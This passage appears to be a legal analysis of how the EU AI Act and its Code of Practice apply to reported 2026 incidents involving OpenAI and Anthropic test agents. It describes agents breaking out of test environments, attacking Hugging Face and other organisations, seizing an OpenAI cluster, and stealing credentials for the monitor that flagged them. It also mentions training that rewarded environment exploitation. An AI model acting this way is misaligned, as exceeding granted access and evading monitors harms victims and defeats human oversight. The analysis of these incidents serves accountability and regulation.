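The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Several overlap with the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

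| Commitment | Known | Alleged or unknown | Related AI Office question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify loss of control and cyber offence as risks | Both companies were testing how well their models could hack | Unknown whether they had considered that a test could itself cause a break-in | How they have changed their risk assessment |
| Assess risks throughout a model's life and continue only if they are acceptable | OpenAI restarted its tests after two alerts; Anthropic's test machines were online by mistake | Bloomberg's sources see a possible failure of risk assessment | All cases in which models breached containment |
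| Put safety measures in place | OpenAI did not have its commercial guardrails running on the July tests | Unknown how well the new measures work | Whether models run in environments they cannot break out of |
| Secure models and infrastructure | Agents took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Unknown whether OpenAI had planned for an attack by its own models | How they protect their models |
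| Use outside evaluators | METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack afterwards | Unknown how much access evaluators had before the tests | Evaluators' access, and what companies do with their advice |
| Send the AI Office a report on each model | The duty applies when a company puts a model on the market | Unknown whether either company updated a report after the break-ins | Whether new models are harder to monitor |
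| Report serious incidents | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack | Filing date unknown; no formal report from Anthropic is public | How many incidents there were and whether they affected the EU |

#### Risks during testing

The chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must use state-of-the-art tests and compare a model's risks with and without its safeguards. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the Code encouraged it to turn the safeguards off in July. But testing without safeguards makes a secure test environment more important, and nothing in the Code justifies a weak one.

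Signatories also accept that they should manage risks during development "before and after a model has been placed on the market". Having signed this, neither company can easily claim that it wasn't expected to manage the risks of its tests. But the wording seems to be written for models that eventually reach the market, and OpenAI's prototype never did. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) raised the same doubt about whether the EU's reporting rules cover the prototype.

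The Code partly addresses this problem with its rules on similar models. A signatory must reassess its safety framework if a serious incident or near miss involving one of its models "or similar models" suggests that its risks are no longer acceptable. It may also have to update its report on a released model for the same reason. Even if the Act does not cover the prototype, OpenAI should probably have reconsidered the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of comparable scale, because of the prototype's behaviour.

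*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the AI Act does not mention near misses, and identifies three parts of the Code that do. A fourth part, the list of what a company should include in an incident report, also mentions them. The AI Office can therefore ask a signatory what it learned from an escape that was too mild to report.

#### The decision to continue

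A signatory promises to keep developing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case its safeguards fail. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July does not fit this promise well, because it came after several of the warning signs described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI could reply that its engineers honestly believed they had fixed the problem. The AI Office would then ask whether anyone had assessed the danger from the agents or whether staff had only repaired a broken service. A written risk assessment from early July would help OpenAI considerably, even if it proved wrong.

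Anthropic's failure to check that its test machines were offline could also count as poor risk assessment under the theory Stanciuc attributes to Bloomberg's sources. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic ignored a warning before it began its review in July.

#### Safety and security measures

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. This is probably the most damaging fact for the company under the Code, which requires suitable safety measures throughout a model's life. OpenAI had a suitable measure and did not use it when testing the models most capable of hacking. It now plans to monitor agents' written reasoning, harden its research systems and centralize its incident response.

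In an article on the technical report, Constantin also writes that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The Code lists changing a model's behaviour through training as one possible safety measure, so the AI Office could ask when OpenAI noticed these rewards and what it did about them.

The Code's security commitment deals mainly with model theft and unauthorised access to models, so it does not obviously cover a model that breaks into another company. It fits the attack on OpenAI's own systems better. According to Constantin, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. Signatories must plan for insider threats, and an agent with stolen credentials poses much the same danger as a malicious employee.

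#### Evaluators, model reports and company culture

Signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises would not have given anyone access to OpenAI's prototype. METR and Redwood Research examined the prototype's behaviour only after the attack, on terms agreed with OpenAI.

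The model reports may be more useful to the AI Office. Usually by the time it releases a model, a signatory must explain in its report why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The AI Office receives these reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If the companies had put the commercial models involved in the break-ins on the EU market, the AI Office should therefore have reports on them and can compare the companies' expectations with what happened.

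One of the AI Office's autumn questions, about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, is particularly close to the Code. The Code's examples of what a model report should cover include written reasoning that people find harder to follow.

Under the Code, companies should also promote a healthy risk culture. The signs listed in the Code include staff who use internal channels to raise concerns and managers who act on those concerns. If true, the New York Times' allegation that OpenAI executives dismissed safety warnings would count against the company. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers, so it may hear about such matters directly.

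### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents. A compliance guide by Agent Liability EU summarises the definition in Article 3(49), under which an incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
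- serious harm to property or the environment.

Breaking into another company's computers is not itself a listed harm, so it meets the Act's definition only if it causes one. The Code is clearer because it sets a reporting deadline for "a serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks. A company could argue that this deadline applies only to breaches that also meet the Act's definition. That argument is reasonable, since a voluntary code cannot change the definition, but it would be awkward for a company that signed a code with a specific deadline for cyberattacks.

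*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible reason the attack was reportable is that it harmed property. The agents took full control of at least one server, obtained credentials for live systems and copied private code, and Hugging Face had to clean up. However, a court would have to decide whether stolen data and repair costs are harm to property and, if so, whether the harm was serious.

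A break-in could also count as a serious incident if it infringed fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. A break-in that exposed many European users' data would have a good chance of qualifying, but a smaller leak might not. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems would require reports only of significant interference with rights on a large scale. The guidance does not cover general-purpose models, but OpenAI and Anthropic could cite it because the same definition of a serious incident applies to both kinds of AI.

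The Hugging Face attack therefore probably meets the definition. Claude's entry into a database with several hundred rows is a weaker case under the Act unless the data was sensitive. The case for reporting it under the Code looks stronger, because it was a cyberattack on a real company.

If the Act covers the model, it makes little difference that the companies were only running tests. Under Recital 115, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

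### Deadlines for the July incidents

Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay". The Code turns this into fixed limits for the initial report:

| Harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

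The time limit runs from the day a company learns that its model was involved. The company must also report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It may depart from these rules only in exceptional circumstances. The five-day limit best fits the break-ins, but the 15-day limit would apply if the only reportable harm was to property or rights.

| Step | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | OpenAI and DseWiki |
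|---|---|---|---|
| Company knew | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 24 July | Some weeks before 5 September |
| Five-day limit | 25 July | 29 July | Unknown |
| 15-day limit | 4 August | 8 August | Unknown |
| Company told the Commission | Before it went public | Before it went public | By 7 September |
| Formal incident report | Filed, date unknown | Unknown | Filed, according to the Commission; date unknown |
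| Company went public | 21 July | 30 July | 5 September |

Foo reported that both companies briefed the Commission before going public, so OpenAI's briefing would have been well within five days. Anthropic's would have been at most a day late, and only if the company waited until 30 July.

A briefing may not count as a report under the Code, which requires the initial report to include the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face attack. There is no public record of Anthropic filing one; it may have done so without announcing it or concluded that it did not need to.

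OpenAI's earlier warnings are fairly weak evidence of late reporting. The agents did not break into Hugging Face until July, so nobody at OpenAI could have known about that incident in late May or on 27 June. The company could have reported that attack late only if staff learned of it between 8 July and the alert on 19 July, and there is no public evidence that they did. The earlier escapes might have required separate reports if they counted as serious cybersecurity breaches. Otherwise, they are mainly evidence of poor risk assessment.

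The Code also requires the companies to provide updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and, within 60 days of its resolution, a final report that analyses the causes. If OpenAI considered the Hugging Face incident resolved when it published its technical report on 26 August, its final report was due by 25 October. The AI Office could then have had that analysis around the time it asked for more information.

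The Commission's published template for these reports has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That seems a strange omission, since companies may have to file several reports on one incident.

### The reports on the wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's record on less serious incidents is harder to establish. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report on DseWiki. Hennis points out that the Commission did not say which provision OpenAI had filed it under.

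Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts this, stating that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. The confirmation to Reuters is probably more reliable, because spokesperson Thomas Regnier discussed the report publicly and Euractiv mentions the wiki only in passing. Euractiv may also have meant that OpenAI had not filed in the form Article 55 requires.

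The filing date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before 5 September. If they knew by mid-August, even the 15-day limit would have expired before the end of August, so a report filed in the first week of September would have been late. A report filed in August could have been on time.

No reporting deadline applied if the wiki case was not a serious incident, and Hennis doubts that it was. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and the agents filled a dormant wiki with messages, which falls far short of serious harm to property. He suggests that OpenAI had reasons to report it anyway, since the company had just said that it needed to disclose more, and under the Code reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

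Hennis also notes that the Code lists public forums among the places a company could monitor for signs of how its models behave, so OpenAI might have found the wiki activity sooner by following the Code. This is fair practical advice, but the Code mentions forums only as an example, and for models already on the market, so OpenAI would not necessarily have broken a commitment by not monitoring them.

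By contrast, OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident by mid-September. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The researchers who made the incident public said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

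If OpenAI's account is correct, the company probably had nothing to report. Even if the researchers are right, the attempt may have caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, though it would be a good example of a near miss that OpenAI should have considered in its risk assessment. Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of the rules but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

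Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. However, OpenAI apparently filed the wiki report for an incident that hardly fits the definition, which suggests a broader interpretation. The company may have had no settled policy. On 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article appeared, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

### Does signing help a company under scrutiny?

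A company's signature on the Code could strengthen the AI Office's case against it. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks but leaves a lot of room to argue about what is enough. The Code is much more specific about when to reassess a model, what to tell the AI Office and how quickly. A signatory that fell short of the Code could hardly claim not to know what good practice was, which would make negligence easier to prove. The Commission has also said in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories are following the Code.

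Signing could also lead to more lenient treatment. The European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty and trust. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail. When the first companies signed in 2025, Bertuzzi wrote that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

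The Commission also said that until August 2026 it would assume signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's first three cases took place during that period, so both companies could cite this promise. It would help most with procedures they were still setting up, but it is a poor excuse for restarting a dangerous test after two alerts.

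The Commission's actions in 2026 give some support to both views. In August it sent its requests mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. Many signatories probably benefited, because the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories. But they seem to have benefited because of the contact rather than because they had signed, and a company outside the Code could presumably have talked to the AI Office too.

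Signing the code did not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from compulsory questions in the autumn, or from the prospect of formal proceedings. MLex reported that Meta, which did not sign, also received a request, but there is no sign that it has had to answer more questions than the two signatories. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic had more serious known incidents.

This is less surprising given the Commission's explanation in its FAQ that signatories benefit from more trust because they are open about how they comply. A company that reports late or gives thin answers weakens the reason for that trust. If the AI Office did find the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, as Constantin relays from Euronews, both had lost some of the trust that came with signing.

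Signing the code could also affect the size of any fine, but the Act does not specify whether making a commitment should lower the fine or breaking one should raise it.
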